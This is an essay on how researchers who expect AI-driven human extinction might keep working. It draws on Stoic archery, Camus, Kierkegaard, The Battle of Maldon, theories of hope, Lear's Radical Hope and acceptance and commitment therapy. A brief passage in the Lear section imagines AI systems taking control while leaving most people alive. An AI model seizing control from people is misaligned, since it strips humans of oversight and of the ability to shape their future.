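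## Why act when success is unlikely?

Sabien asks readers to judge themselves by their efforts. The Stoics, a school of philosophers who taught in Greece and Rome from about 300 BC, gave much the same advice. Readers of the AI essays have also turned to the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard and to an Old English poem about a lost battle, and Albert Camus wrote a novel about a doctor who fights an epidemic without expecting to defeat it. These works all describe people who act with little or no chance of success, but they differ on whether such people should still want to succeed.

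### What is up to us

*The Handbook (Encheiridion) of Epictetus* begins with the claim that our opinions, desires and actions are up to us, while our bodies, property and reputations are not. Epictetus, who was born a slave and taught philosophy around AD 100, says that anyone who treats her health or reputation as fully her own will be upset when she loses it, and will blame gods and other people.

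Epictetus separates a person's choices from everything else. On his view, a researcher controls whether she attempts an experiment but not whether it succeeds. Duleba instead divides problems into those people control and those they don't, which fits AI risk badly.

Someone who expects to fail still has to choose carefully. Epictetus, in *How magnanimity is consistent with care*, compares life to a game of dice. The dice are neither good nor bad, and nobody knows how they will fall, but the player's job is to use the throw skilfully. He also describes a passenger on a sea voyage, who can choose the captain, the crew and the day. If a storm comes, the passenger has already done his part. If the ship sinks, he drowns without screaming or blaming God, because he knows that everything that comes into existence must perish.

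Epictetus's dice player can't choose the roll, just as Ladish's card player can't choose her cards. But Ladish's player badly wants to win, while Epictetus thinks a wise person would care only about playing well.

### Cicero's archer

The Stoics held that good character, or virtue, is the only true good and is enough for a happy life. In *De Finibus*, Cicero's dialogues on the rival schools of ethics, a Stoic speaker explains this with an archer. On the usual reading, the archer's ultimate goal is to do everything he can to shoot straight. The speaker says that hitting the mark is "to be chosen" but not "to be desired". The Stoics thought of health and wealth in the same way. A sensible person prefers health to illness and takes care of herself, but if she falls ill anyway, she has lost nothing she needs to live well.

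In *Stoicism and the Art of Archery*, Sellars traces the archer comparison to Antipater, who led the Stoic school in the second century BC. For Antipater's archer, what matters is shooting well, since the arrow's flight also depends on things he can't control.

This would help a researcher whose work has a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving humanity. Her ultimate aim is to work well, which she can do now. Whether her effort was worthwhile no longer depends on the odds, but she still has to consider them when choosing what to work on, just as an archer has to allow for the wind.

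### Why aim at a target that isn't good?

Critics soon objected that the archer seems to have no reason to aim at the target if hitting it isn't good and missing it isn't bad. Later in the same work, Cicero presses this objection, arguing that if honourable conduct is the only good, nobody has a reason to look after their health, manage their property or take part in government. Honourable conduct would then be empty too, because it largely consists of doing such things well. He adds that Chrysippus, who did most to turn Stoicism into a system, had used these arguments against Ariston, a Stoic who thought external things didn't differ in value at all.

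Carneades, who led Plato's Academy in the second century BC, turned the objection into a dilemma. *Of Archery and Virtue* (Klein 2014) reconstructs his argument from Cicero. Carneades said every skill serves something outside itself, as medicine serves health and navigation serves a safe arrival. If virtue is the skill of living, as the Stoics claimed, it must also serve something outside itself, such as health or prosperity. The Stoics could count those results as part of happiness, but then bad luck could ruin a good person's life. Otherwise, they had to admit that people have two ultimate goals, acting well and getting what they act for.

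The Stoics rejected the first step of the argument. A dancer's skill serves nothing beyond the dance, but games are a more useful example because players do aim at something. In a case Klein borrows from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, nobody cares whether a small plastic ball sits in a hole, but putting it there from 220 yards with a single stroke is a real achievement. The golfer has to aim at the hole or she isn't playing golf, though all the value is in how she plays. Epictetus makes the same point with a ball game, in which skilled players throw and catch with great care but don't think the ball is important. He says Socrates played this way at his trial, when the "ball" was his life and his children's future.

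Klein thinks that many scholars have misread Cicero's archer. Because this archer sets out only to aim well, while ordinary archers want to hit the target, Klein takes the passage as a reply to someone, probably Carneades, who had compared virtue with archery.

The reply shows that a person can try hard for something she doesn't think is good in itself. But preventing extinction is unlike golf. A golfer would refuse a device that dropped every ball into the hole, because it would spoil the game, while a researcher offered a button that made AI safe should press it at once, even if it made her life's work unnecessary.

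A Stoic would press the button too, and would say that only a bad person would let billions die to keep an interesting job. That is surely right, but it is hard to explain why unless the deaths are bad in themselves. The Stoics could answer only that nature gave people a preference for life and that following nature is reasonable.

### Would a Stoic regret the end of the world?

According to Klein, Stoicism leaves no room for rational regret if a person has acted well. A doctor should do everything she can to cure her patient, but if she is fully rational she won't desire the cure, because desiring it would be a mistake about what is good.

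Yudkowsky, by contrast, writes in "Death with Dignity", "My utility function isn't up for grabs", meaning that he won't change what he values to make his situation easier to bear. Dignity points give him something else to aim for, but he still regrets the loss of his planet.

The Stoics could give up regret partly because they trusted the universe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epictetus (55–135 C.E.)* explains that he taught people to accept fate because it comes from a divine intelligence that makes the world as good as it can be. He compares a person to a foot, which on its own would rather stay clean, but as part of a body should be ready to step in mud, tread on thorns and even be cut off for the good of the whole.

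The comparison works badly for extinction, since no human community would be left to benefit from the sacrifice. A Stoic might reply that the whole is the universe, not humanity. Many Stoics believed that the world regularly ends in fire and begins again. The AI essays don't offer that consolation, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect a benevolent universe to put things right.

According to Epictetus, Chrysippus said he would choose whatever favoured his health as long as he didn't know what would happen. But if he knew he was fated to be ill, he would want to be ill. By this reasoning, a Stoic with a p(doom) of 98% should keep working for survival, since he doesn't know the outcome. If he became certain of extinction, he should want it, whereas Yudkowsky would still regret it at any probability.

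Aristotle's view fits the AI essays better than the Stoics' does. Klein explains that Aristotle distinguished a doctor's job, doing everything possible for the patient, from the goal of medicine, which is health. A doctor whose patient dies may have done her whole job and still been right to want the patient to live. Sabien's idea that a person can achieve victory whatever happens sounds Stoic, but he also admits that the end of the species would be traumatic, which puts him closer to Aristotle.

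### Sisyphus and the doctor

Camus, who did not believe in a divine plan, wrote the essay *The Myth of Sisyphus* in 1940 as France fell to Germany. In it, he asks whether someone who finds no meaning in life has a reason to kill himself. He answers no. His hero is Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to push a rock up a mountain for ever. Each time he reaches the top, the rock rolls back down.

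Camus is most interested in Sisyphus as he walks down to fetch the rock. Sisyphus knows his torment will never end. This knowledge makes the story tragic, because the work would hardly be torture if he hoped to succeed. But Camus thinks it also makes him stronger than his rock, since he goes back anyway. Camus concludes that the struggle is enough to fill a man's heart, and that we must imagine Sisyphus happy.

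Camus calls this attitude revolt. It differs from resignation because the person never consents to his fate, even when he is certain of it, and from hope because he doesn't look for rescue. The hope Camus rejects is mostly faith in an afterlife, or in some great cause that will give life its meaning later. A researcher can believe that the chance of survival is 2% without hoping in this sense, because that belief is only an estimate.

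Camus's idea of revolt has a lot in common with Yudkowsky's rule that people should keep living mentally in the real world, however sad it is. But Sisyphus is a poor model for an AI risk researcher. He has only one rock and no decisions to make, and nobody would benefit if the rock stayed at the top. A researcher who needs only the struggle could be just as satisfied by a difficult project that helps nobody.

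In Camus's novel *The Plague* (1947), Dr Bernard Rieux treats victims of an epidemic in the sealed-off Algerian city of Oran. His friend Tarrou tells him that his victories will never last. Rieux knows this and calls the plague a never-ending defeat, but he doesn't see that as a reason to stop fighting it.

Rieux never learns to love his situation. After a small boy dies in agony, a priest suggests that people should perhaps love what they can't understand. Rieux replies that until he dies, he will refuse to love a world where children suffer like that. Epictetus would have told him to accept the boy's death as part of the whole.

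He also chooses his actions by what they will do for his patients. Early in the epidemic, when officials are reluctant to use the word "plague", he tells them the word hardly matters and warns that half the town will die if they act as though that couldn't happen. He wants isolation measures straight away.

But Rieux can save some patients even if he never defeats the disease. A researcher trying to prevent extinction may never have that kind of partial success, since humanity either survives or doesn't. She can count Yudkowsky's dignity points instead of saved patients, but they are less satisfying because nobody can see them and, if humanity dies out anyway, they won't have kept anyone alive.

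### Kierkegaard's two knights

Kierkegaard's *Fear and Trembling* (1843) is about Abraham, whom God commands to sacrifice his son Isaac. The book explains what is remarkable about Abraham by describing two kinds of "knight", which it illustrates with the story of a young man who loves a princess he can never marry.

The knight of infinite resignation admits that he can't marry the princess. He keeps loving her and doesn't settle for someone else, but he no longer expects anything in the world to satisfy his love, and so finds a painful kind of peace. It makes no difference to him if she marries a prince, because his love no longer depends on what she does.

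The knight of faith gives her up just as completely, then believes he will have her in this life, because everything is possible for God. He knows this is absurd by any human calculation. Abraham likewise raises the knife while believing he will keep Isaac. Kierkegaard imagines that a knight of faith might look like a tax collector walking home and looking forward to his dinner.

Readers of Sabien's essay debated the knight of infinite resignation. Someone who follows Sabien no longer lets her sense of who she is depend on whether the world survives, much as the knight no longer depends on the princess.

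The researcher differs from the knight of infinite resignation, who has accepted that the marriage is impossible and so has no reason to look for a way to bring it about. Sabien's victory condition is to do one's best throughout, and a researcher who stopped looking for ways to prevent the catastrophe would fail to meet it. She would become like the knight only if she accepted the peace of resignation and stopped working.

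Yudkowsky tells people to face almost certain death and prepare for a miracle, but he warns them not to count on it. Kierkegaard's knight of faith may seem similar, but he is sure that what he has calculated to be impossible will happen. Yudkowsky would say that a researcher who reasoned this way without believing in God had stepped out of reality.

The tax collector's dinner is more like the picnic that Soares recommends after looking at the worst facts. Soares asks people only to enjoy the picnic, not to believe that all will be well.

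### Courage as strength fails

In reply to Mayer's essay on being at peace with doom, one reader offered lines of verse about hearts that grow bolder as power lessens. The lines derive from *The Battle of Maldon*, an Old English poem about a battle the English lost to Vikings in Essex in 991. In the translation on the University of Cambridge's page about the poem, an old warrior, Byrhtwold, tells the survivors that "spirit must be greater as our strength diminishes".

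According to the University of Cambridge summary, the English start in a strong position, defending a causeway that the Vikings can't cross. The Vikings ask the English leader, Byrhtnoth, to let them over the river so the battle can begin, and he agrees. The poet blames his *ofermod*, a word that probably means pride, though scholars disagree. The Vikings kill Byrhtnoth, and a man named Godric flees with his brothers, which makes defeat inevitable. The remaining warriors swear to fight on.

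Most of the warriors are young, as the teaching site Old English Aerobics points out, and they hold their ground or advance even as defeat becomes more certain. Byrhtwold wants only to lie beside his dead lord. Godric, whom the poet distinguishes from the Godric who ran away, kills as many Vikings as he can until he falls.

These men treat worse odds as a reason for more courage, while the researcher stays in bed because the odds are so poor. A LessWrong commenter defended "Death with Dignity" similarly, writing that soldiers who face awful odds decide to fight to their last breath rather than persuade themselves that a miracle will save them.

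The men of Maldon fight for loyalty and honour, which they can have even if they lose. This attitude also affects their tactics, because it leads them to press forward when a retreat might have saved some of them for a later battle. By Yudkowsky's definition, an advance earns dignity only if it improves the chance of survival, and Byrhtwold never asks whether it does.

Byrhtnoth's decision at the causeway was worse. J. R. R. Tolkien, who taught Old English at Oxford, thought it was wrong and too foolish to be heroic. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout, arguing that "heroism" would be more motivating and no less accurate. It might well motivate people, but a leader who wants to look heroic may give up an advantage, as Byrhtnoth did.

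The verse under Mayer's essay comes from Tolkien's play about the aftermath of the battle, *The Homecoming of Beorhtnoth Beorhthelm's Son* (1953). Tolkien added to the Old English speech a promise that the mind won't falter "though doom shall come and dark conquer". In the play, a young man speaks the lines half asleep, and his older, more sensible companion dislikes them and calls them heathen.

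Honour also depends on an audience more than the poem suggests. People still read about Byrhtwold a thousand years later, but if humanity dies out, nobody will be left to read about the last alignment researchers. An act can be brave even if everyone who knew of it is dead, so another LessWrong commenter went too far in arguing that dignity exists only in human minds and therefore won't matter if humanity dies out. But researchers who work mainly to be admired by later generations won't get that admiration if there are no later generations.

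### Who still wants to win?

Suppose a researcher can either spend a year on the dull work of checking an AI company's safety tests, which would slightly improve humanity's chances, or make a dramatic last stand that everyone would admire but that would change nothing. The table shows how each figure's views might guide her.

| Model | Does the person still want the result? | How does this affect the plan? |
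|---|---|---|
| Stoic archer | Prefers it, but doesn't need it | Checks the tests, because a good archer picks the best shot |
| Sisyphus | No, the struggle is enough | Gives no reason to prefer either plan |
| Dr Rieux | Yes | Checks the tests, because they may save people |
| Knight of infinite resignation | Keeps the love, but expects nothing from the world | Stops planning |
| Knight of faith | Yes, and is sure of getting it | May rely on something impossible |
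| Byrhtwold | Wants loyalty and honour more than victory | May choose the last stand |

Yudkowsky is closest to Rieux. Both expect to lose, still want to win, and judge a plan by whether it helps. Mayer is closer to the Stoics, since he quiets the wish for a good outcome and chooses the plan by deliberate reasoning. Ladish wants the result as much as Rieux does, but unlike Rieux, he also keeps imagining the good future.

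The Stoic archer and Rieux choose the same plan in theory, but which of them a researcher imitates may matter in practice, because nobody is a perfect Stoic. Turner worried that people search less hard for a way into the vault when they don't badly want to get their mother out. If he is right, a researcher who trains herself not to want survival might settle for the first respectable plan she finds. But if wanting it makes her so miserable that she can't work, she would do better to imitate the archer.

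## Can one hope without expecting success?

Three of the AI essays give conflicting advice about hope. Ladish thinks people can keep it while admitting that the odds are terrible. Mayer advises people to stop clinging to slim hopes. Ruby, in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, refuses to draw hope from the thought that "there's a chance", and regards doing so as bending one's beliefs to feel better.

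Yet Ruby guesses that humanity has perhaps a 3% or 5% chance of getting lucky, and the guide describes Ruby's own work as "creating space for miracles". Ruby is tempted to round the estimate down to zero, because uncertainty is hard to bear and bad news hurts less if you have already given up. So the three writers could disagree about hope even if they agreed about the odds.

### A desire and a possibility

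On the standard account in philosophy, to hope for something is to want it and to believe that it is possible but not certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) quotes a version by J. P. Day, who requires only that the hoper give the outcome "some degree of probability, however small". A patient can therefore hope for a miraculous cure that she doesn't expect. On one common analysis, optimism also requires believing that the outcome is more likely than not.

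Someone with a p(doom) of 98% can therefore hope for survival without being an optimist. Whether her hope is rational is a separate question, and some philosophers think hope is rational only if the hoped-for outcome has some minimum probability.

By this definition Ladish and Ruby both hope, since they want humanity to survive and think it might. Yudkowsky does too, since his "0%" is a rounded figure. Only the person in Mayer's extreme case, who is certain of doom, can't hope. But Ladish and Yudkowsky clearly differ in a way the definition doesn't cover.

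The philosopher Adrienne Martin illustrates the problem with two cancer patients, Alan and Bess. According to Stonestreet's review of Martin's *How We Hope*, both have run out of standard treatments and join an early trial of a drug that has a 1% chance of helping them. Bess says she joined for that chance, while Alan says he joined to help future patients. Bess seems to hope more than Alan does, although both know the odds and want a cure equally badly. Fredericks (2016), who also reviewed the book, contrasts a person who says "It is unlikely, but possible" with one who says "It is possible, but unlikely".

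Philosophers have suggested several further requirements for hope. Luc Bovens thinks that hopeful people form mental images of what they want. That fits Ladish, who enjoys imagining the far future, but people in despair can also picture what they are losing. Duleba does so deliberately when she grieves. Andrew Chignell suggests instead that hopeful people focus on the fact that the outcome is possible, while people in despair focus on how improbable it is. Ariel Meirav thinks hope depends on seeing whatever controls the outcome, such as nature or God, as good. But people hope for justice under governments they consider bad, and a researcher can hope for survival while thinking that the AI companies are reckless.

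### Acting as if the chance were good

Pettit (2004), in *Hope and Its Place in Mind*, starts from advice given to people hiring a builder. If the agreed price is $100,000, they should make all their other decisions about the house as if it will cost $110,000. They needn't believe the higher figure. They set their belief aside, act on the safer assumption, and stick to it even if the price of some material falls.

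Pettit thinks that hope, in its more substantial form, works the same way in the other direction. A person whose confidence is so low that she might lose heart acts as if the outcome she wants will happen, or at least has a good chance. This protects her from paralysis and keeps her steady as the evidence shifts from week to week. The steadiness is useful even to someone fairly confident.

Many people find a 10% chance of success so depressing that they make it smaller. Pettit says that hope lets them give success the 10% chance it really has, but he doesn't claim that it improves on those odds. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of working if the team tries properly and a 3% chance if they are too dejected to do so. Hope can recover the missing 7 percentage points, but it won't raise the chance above 10%.

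Pettit denies that this is self-deception, because the hopeful person can openly admit what she is doing, as the builder's client can. He does call it a kind of make-believe, and he accepts that she may ask people not to go over the evidence with her, in case she loses hope.

This conflicts with Yudkowsky's rule that people should keep mentally living in the world they think is real. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that today's safety methods will work on far more capable AI. She can refine those methods or look for something to do if they fail. If she acts as if they have a good chance, she will probably refine them, even though she expects them to fail. And if she has asked her colleagues not to show her the evidence, she may not hear that the methods have failed a test.

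If the builder's client turns out to be wrong in her assumption, she has $10,000 left over, whereas the researcher may have spent her career on the wrong problem. Pettit could reply that a researcher who is too discouraged to work helps nobody. That is true, but she needs the hopeful assumption only to keep working. She could choose her project using the 5% figure and then work on it without asking every morning whether everything is doomed. Pettit compares hope to a plan, which people settle on and then follow until they learn something new. Used like this, his advice is close to Bensinger's suggestion that people absorb the grim facts first and think about outs from day to day, though she would still have to drop the part of Pettit's advice about not hearing the evidence.

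### Taking the chance as it is

Martin objects that hopeful people don't usually describe themselves as acting as if the odds were better. They think the actual odds are good enough to try.

On her account, a hopeful person wants an outcome and gives it a probability. She treats that probability as high enough to permit activities such as making plans, daydreaming about the outcome or feeling optimistic, and she treats her desire as a reason to do them. The probability has to fit the evidence, but what it permits depends on the person's other aims. Stonestreet explains that the same slim chance may permit one person to plan for the future and another only to fantasise. If someone asks Bess to justify her optimism, she can answer that she knows the chance is remote, but that using it to stay optimistic is the only way she will hold herself together.

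Martin's account largely avoids the conflict with Yudkowsky because, unlike Pettit's, it doesn't involve believing one probability and acting on another. A researcher who puts the chance of success at 2% can search for outs, prepare for a lucky break and enjoy imagining a good future without telling herself that any of it is likely. Similarly, a candidate who is far behind in the polls can write a victory speech, as long as she doesn't give up the lease on her flat as if she expected to win.

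Feelings are harder to keep in line with the odds than plans are. Ruby suspects that many people who give a 3% chance of success feel it is much higher. Ruby also recalls Yudkowsky remarking that most people can't work hard on a plan unless they feel it has at least a 70% chance. If he is right, Bess may be cheerful only because part of her has stopped believing the 1%. Martin would call that irrational, but Bess might not notice it. One sign is surprise when yet another project fails, since a researcher who really expects failure shouldn't be surprised by it.

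The philosopher Catherine Rioux argues that people can seriously commit to a difficult goal without believing they will achieve it, because hope can motivate and justify the necessary actions instead. If she is right, Sabien was wrong to think that people need a plan they expect to work. But her argument concerns what a committed person has to believe, and it can't show how many people are able to work hard with only hope to motivate them.

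Martin's account also helps distinguish the AI writers. Ladish treats a slim chance as reason enough for both his plans and his good spirits. Ruby prepares for a miracle but won't take comfort in the thought of one. Mayer keeps planning but tries to quiet his desire for success, so he has given up most of what Martin means by hope. None of them has to believe anything false, and all three could choose the same project.

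Their advice assumes that people have some control over whether they hope, but some readers may find that they can't stop hoping, or can't start. Stonestreet imagines Alan saying "I can't help hoping that this drug will provide a cure after all". Alan seems to have a hope that he considers unwarranted. This is awkward for Mayer, and also for Martin, who thinks that part of hoping is judging that you have good reason to hope.

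Giving up hope might also be a loss even when hope does no good. Bovens argues that hoping for someone's welfare is part of loving them, since love involves thinking about how they will fare. In *Fundamental Hope and Practical Identity*, Blöser and Stahl argue that some hopes are rational because they help make a person who she is. A father who hopes that his daughter will grow up may be right to keep hoping, even if hoping neither improves her chances nor makes him feel better.

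### Eagleton's case against optimism

The British literary critic Terry Eagleton is stricter about what counts as hope. In *Hope Without Optimism* (2015), he treats optimism as a quirk of temperament. Optimists expect things to go well because they are optimists, so their expectation is not evidence about the future. A hopeful person, by contrast, should be able to point to some feature of the situation that makes her hope credible. Eagleton also thinks optimism can hinder change, because people see a need to transform their situation only if they recognise how bad it is.

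Pettit similarly distinguishes optimism, a spontaneous habit of forming beliefs, from hope, which people sustain on purpose and can defend if asked. But Pettit defends hope because it keeps people going, while Eagleton wants a reason to think that what they hope for could happen.

By Eagleton's standard, "there's a chance" is a poor reason for hope because it is true of almost anything. Ladish said he knew of no outs, so he couldn't point to a plan, but he could say that the problem is young and people have barely begun to look for one. That reason meets Eagleton's standard, but it is weak and will get weaker if many more people look and find nothing.

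### Plenty Coups and the Crow

Sometimes people can't say what they are hoping for, let alone how it might come about. The philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear wrote *Radical Hope* (2006) about such a case. The Crow, a nomadic people of the American West, lived by hunting buffalo and fought other tribes for hunting territory. Near the end of the nineteenth century, under heavy pressure, they gave up this way of life and moved onto a reservation. Their chief, Plenty Coups, said many years later that when the buffalo went away his people's hearts fell to the ground, and that "After this nothing happened."

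Charles Taylor, another philosopher, explains in The New York Review of Books why Lear doesn't take these words as a sign of depression. The Crow gained honour by "counting coups", acts of bravery such as planting a stick in front of the enemy and defending that spot to the death. Once tribal warfare ended, a Crow warrior could no longer count coups, or even try to. Lear compares two people who want a buffalo burger. One hears from the waiter that the last buffalo is dead. The other lives in a future without restaurants, where nothing could count as ordering. The Crow were in the second person's position with nearly everything that had mattered to them.

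Plenty Coups took guidance from a dream. It foretold the end of the old life, but it also promised that the Crow would come through if they learned to listen like the chickadee, a bird that watches others and learns from them. The dream didn't show what a good life would then be. Lear calls this hope radical because the people who hold it don't yet have the concepts to understand the good they hope for.

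Though his hope was vague, Plenty Coups had a definite policy. He led his people into farming and an alliance with the United States, which he never fully trusted. He urged young Crow to go to university so that white people couldn't use knowledge to oppress them, and he led delegations to Washington that helped the tribe keep control of large territories. Sitting Bull, the Sioux chief, thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the government at all. Lear declines to say which of them was right, but Taylor thinks Lear's account favours Plenty Coups as the more realistic.

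Martin uses the same case to argue that a hope like this can't be disappointed. If nobody can picture the outcome, nothing that happens can count as evidence that it has become less likely. That protects people against despair, but it would be a serious flaw in a research plan. Plenty Coups seems to have kept his hope separate from his plans, since he held on to the hope whatever happened and watched closely to see which policies worked.

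### Does radical hope need survivors?

The Crow lost their way of life, but, as Taylor stresses, many of them survived. About a century later, Lear saw what their survival had made possible when Nina Sanders became the first Crow curator of an exhibition at the Field Museum in Chicago. In *Radical Hope Retrospective*, a University of Notre Dame interview, he recalls that she had struggled for a year over how to present her people's history. At the celebration, a tribal leader told her, "You have counted coups today." Plenty Coups could not have foreseen this new meaning of counting coups, which depended on living people who remembered the old one.

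Radical hope is hope for a life after a disaster, so it can't be a hope for humanity if the disaster is human extinction. Someone might still hope that another species, or the AI itself, will one day have good lives. That could fit Lear's definition, but it differs from the hope of the Crow, who hoped for a future of their own.

Lear's example applies better to a catastrophe that people survive. If AI systems took control and left most people alive, the survivors might find that politics, careers and ambition no longer made sense, much as war stopped making sense to the Crow. They could hope for a worthwhile life before anyone knew what it would look like.

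A pessimist hoping before any catastrophe can know what to hope for but see no way to reach it. Dreyfus, in *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, criticises Lear for wavering between a way of life that has become impossible and one that has become unintelligible. Yudkowsky thinks survival is practically out of reach, but he knows exactly what it would be when he tells people to prepare for a miracle. His position is closer to that of a patient who hopes for a treatment nobody has invented than to that of Plenty Coups.

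Lear later wrote about human extinction, after an audience member at a conference on climate change said of humanity, "we will not be missed," and people laughed. According to The Hedgehog Review (2023), Lear thought the joke let them imagine handing out humanity's punishment instead of suffering it, and he took it as a sign of deeper despair. The Point quotes him as writing that "Being remembered, mourned, honored is a persisting good". Human extinction would end that good for everyone who has ever lived, including the Crow.

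The Crow don't take their own survival for granted either. Soon after Lear began his first talk about his book at their tribal college, an elder asked who his people were. He said he was Jewish. The elders then asked how the Jews had avoided dying out, because they weren't sure there would still be a Crow tribe in fifty years.

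## What does acceptance and commitment therapy add?

Ruby won't take comfort from a slim chance of survival, and so needs another way to deal with the dread. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, which Ruby published in April 2025, takes its method largely from acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT). People in ACT learn to make room for painful feelings and get on with what matters to them, instead of waiting until they feel better. The therapist doesn't have to show that a fear is exaggerated, which makes ACT attractive to people who think their fear is justified.

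### How the therapy works

The psychologists Hayes, Strosahl and Wilson (2012), who developed ACT, argue in *Psychological Flexibility as a Unified Model of Human Functioning* that pain is a natural part of life, but that people suffer more than they need to when they organise their lives around avoiding it. The therapy aims to build "psychological flexibility", the ability to stay in touch with what is happening now and to persist or change course as one's values require. Each of the therapy's six parts counters a habit that makes people rigid.

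| Process | Habit it counters | What the person practises |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Fighting or fleeing feelings | Letting a feeling rise and fall, with some curiosity about it |
| Defusion | Treating thoughts as facts | Noticing a thought as a thought |
| Contact with the present | Getting lost in the past or future | Bringing attention back to what is happening now |
| Self-as-context | Clinging to a fixed story about oneself | Observing thoughts and feelings from a steady point of view |
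| Values | Acting to please others or avoid guilt | Choosing what to stand for |
| Committed action | Doing nothing, or acting on impulse | Taking steps that fit the values, and starting again after a lapse |

Defusion is the least familiar of these. In one exercise, the therapist and client repeat the word "milk" aloud for about 30 seconds, until it is only a funny noise. They then do the same with a word that troubles the client, such as "loser". Hayes and colleagues cite experiments in which the troubling thought became less believable and less distressing afterwards. Clients can also put a few words in front of the thought. *The Six Core Processes of ACT*, a summary from ACBS, the therapy's professional association, gives the example "I am having the thought that I am no good."

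### Why fighting a feeling can strengthen it

When experimenters tell people to suppress a thought, they later have it more often than people who weren't told to suppress it. The rebound is strongest in the place or mood in which they first tried to suppress the thought. Hayes and colleagues note that the instruction contains the thought, so someone who tells themselves not to think about extinction has just thought about it.

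In other cases avoidance works but does too much harm. A man who dreads what will happen to his friends' children can feel better if he stops visiting those friends. The relief is immediate, which makes the habit hard to break, and he gradually loses the friends.

The wider evidence is less one-sided. Suppressing a feeling had almost no average effect in the experiments that Webb and colleagues combined, so it may be ineffective rather than harmful, at least in the short term. Hayes and colleagues also accept that avoidance can be sensible in some settings, such as a nurse's shift in an emergency room, but they object to using it everywhere. A researcher who puts her dread aside for an hour to run a meeting is doing what the nurse does, but if she skips every meeting where somebody might mention forecasts, she is organizing her work around avoiding dread.

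### An illustration

In this invented exchange, Maya, a policy analyst, puts p(doom) at 90%. She tells a therapist that she reads AI forecasts every evening, has stopped calling her pregnant sister, and can't finish a briefing for a legislator because nothing she does will matter. The therapist doesn't question the 90% but asks what the reading does for her. Maya says it feels like dealing with the problem, though the dread is always worse by midnight.

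He asks her to say, "I'm having the thought that nothing I do will matter." She does, then objects that the thought might be true. "It might," he says. "Will reading until midnight make it any less true?" He asks where in her body she feels the dread. She feels it in her chest, and for a minute she pays attention to it, her breathing and the traffic outside, without trying to make the dread stop. It doesn't stop, but she notices that she has watched it come and go many times.

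Then he asks what she would do this week if the dread were still there. Maya says she wants to be honest with people in power, and that she misses her sister. She decides to finish the briefing by Thursday and ring her sister on Sunday, whether or not she feels better by then.

A traditional cognitive therapist might have asked Maya for the evidence behind her thought. Her ACT therapist asked only whether acting on it was helping her. This avoids an argument about AI that they couldn't settle in an hour, but "nothing I do will matter" is partly a factual claim. If no legislator ever reads her briefings, Maya should find other work. Watching the thought go by won't show her whether any do, so she needs to ask somebody who knows.

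Defusion could also distort a forecast. According to ACBS, people who practise it usually come to believe a thought less, or become less attached to it. That helps when the thought is "I am a loser", but if Maya repeated "doom" for 30 seconds and her p(doom) fell to 60%, she would have changed her estimate without learning anything about AI. She could guard against this by writing the number down and revising it only when she has new evidence.

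### Values and goals

In ACT, a value is a quality people want their actions to have, such as honesty or care. A goal is a result they can reach or miss. Maya can complete a goal, such as finishing the briefing by Thursday, but being honest has no end point.

Hayes and colleagues give the example of someone who values equality between men and women. She may never see it, but she can work towards it all her life. They also describe a man who wants to be a loving father. If he became bedridden, he could no longer do many things with his children, but he could still tell them stories and comfort them when they were hurt. Their most extreme case is the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, who spent part of the Second World War in Nazi concentration camps. He didn't know whether his wife was alive or he would see her again, but he found many ways to keep her in mind.

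Sabien's advice to define victory as having done one's best gives the discouraged researcher a test she can expect to pass. Acceptance and commitment therapy instead has her follow her values, which aren't a test because she never completes them. If she spends a week avoiding her work, Hayes and colleagues would have her take responsibility for the lapse and turn back towards what she values.

They also say that people should choose their values freely, not for reasons, since a decision based on reasons can weaken when the reasons change. That is useful if Maya's p(doom) rises from 90% to 95%, because her care for her sister never depended on the number. Choosing without reasons would be a bad way to pick a research project, because that choice should change when the reasons for it do.

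### Ruby's version

Ruby wrote the guide after becoming a parent, and admits not knowing whether the child will reach adolescence. Ruby credits ACT and two related approaches, but never found a description of the exact method used in the guide. The guide's main instruction is "Accept the emotions, commit to pursuing the value."

Acceptance here applies only to emotions. Ruby thinks people can tolerate almost any feeling, though some are very inconvenient, and that they can feel several at once. Thoughts of doom may make a good meal slightly worse for Ruby, but it is still a good meal. Ruby calls the alternative "Struggling", which means treating a feeling as an emergency that has to end immediately. Someone who is struggling may rush into any plan that seems likely to bring relief. Ruby therefore recommends learning to pause between having a feeling and responding to it, long enough to ask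 whether the response would help.

Hayes and colleagues also want people to accept facts they can't change, such as a father's death. Ruby doesn't object to that, but extinction hasn't happened, and Ruby still wants to prevent it.

The guide then separates legitimate ways of changing a feeling from illegitimate ones. A person may change the reality that causes the feeling or make her beliefs truer, but she may not adopt a comforting falsehood or turn her attention away in a manner that makes her worse at dealing with the problem. Ruby approves of keeping a gratitude journal, which directs attention to good things without hiding the bad ones, but not of drugs or addictive video games.

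The reader who slept better after giving up *The Precipice* at bedtime would probably pass too. He wasn't going to reduce the risk at that hour, and he could still think about it during the day. But someone who stops reading about AI altogether because it upsets her won't know whether she has missed something she could have acted on.

Ruby leans the other way and has chosen to be a "Looker", someone who looks at the doom. Ruby thinks that almost everyone looks too little and that nobody will get the amount exactly right, so Ruby would rather look too much, even if that does Ruby some harm. This is the weakest part of the guide, because one person's extra looking doesn't make up for other people's neglect unless it leads to some action. It also fits badly with ACT, which aims for flexible attention. One commenter thought the guide sounded like obsessive-compulsive disorder, with mental rituals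 to keep the belief in doom high for as many hours a day as possible. The commenter recommended exposure and response prevention, in which people face what frightens them without performing their usual ritual, and suggested that Ruby spend a few minutes arguing privately that p(doom) is close to zero. Ruby already recommends the same treatment for readers who can think of nothing but doom, but has them face doom itself.

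### Accepting without giving up, and the reverse

In a companion post, *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them*, Ruby judges other writers by whether they both make room for the feelings and keep pursuing what they value. Turner's essay on the mother in the vault keeps up the pursuit but doesn't make room for the feelings. Ruby finds that it reads like a pep talk and feels close to denial, and suggests that people drawn to it sit with their estimate for a while before they start to fight.

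In an essay about the atomic bomb, C. S. Lewis told readers to let the bomb find them working, bathing the children or playing darts, not huddled together in fear. Ruby likes the advice to go on living but objects that Lewis treats the bomb as something people can only wait for. Even if that was true of the bomb, Ruby thinks ordinary citizens of democracies can still put pressure on their governments and companies over AI.

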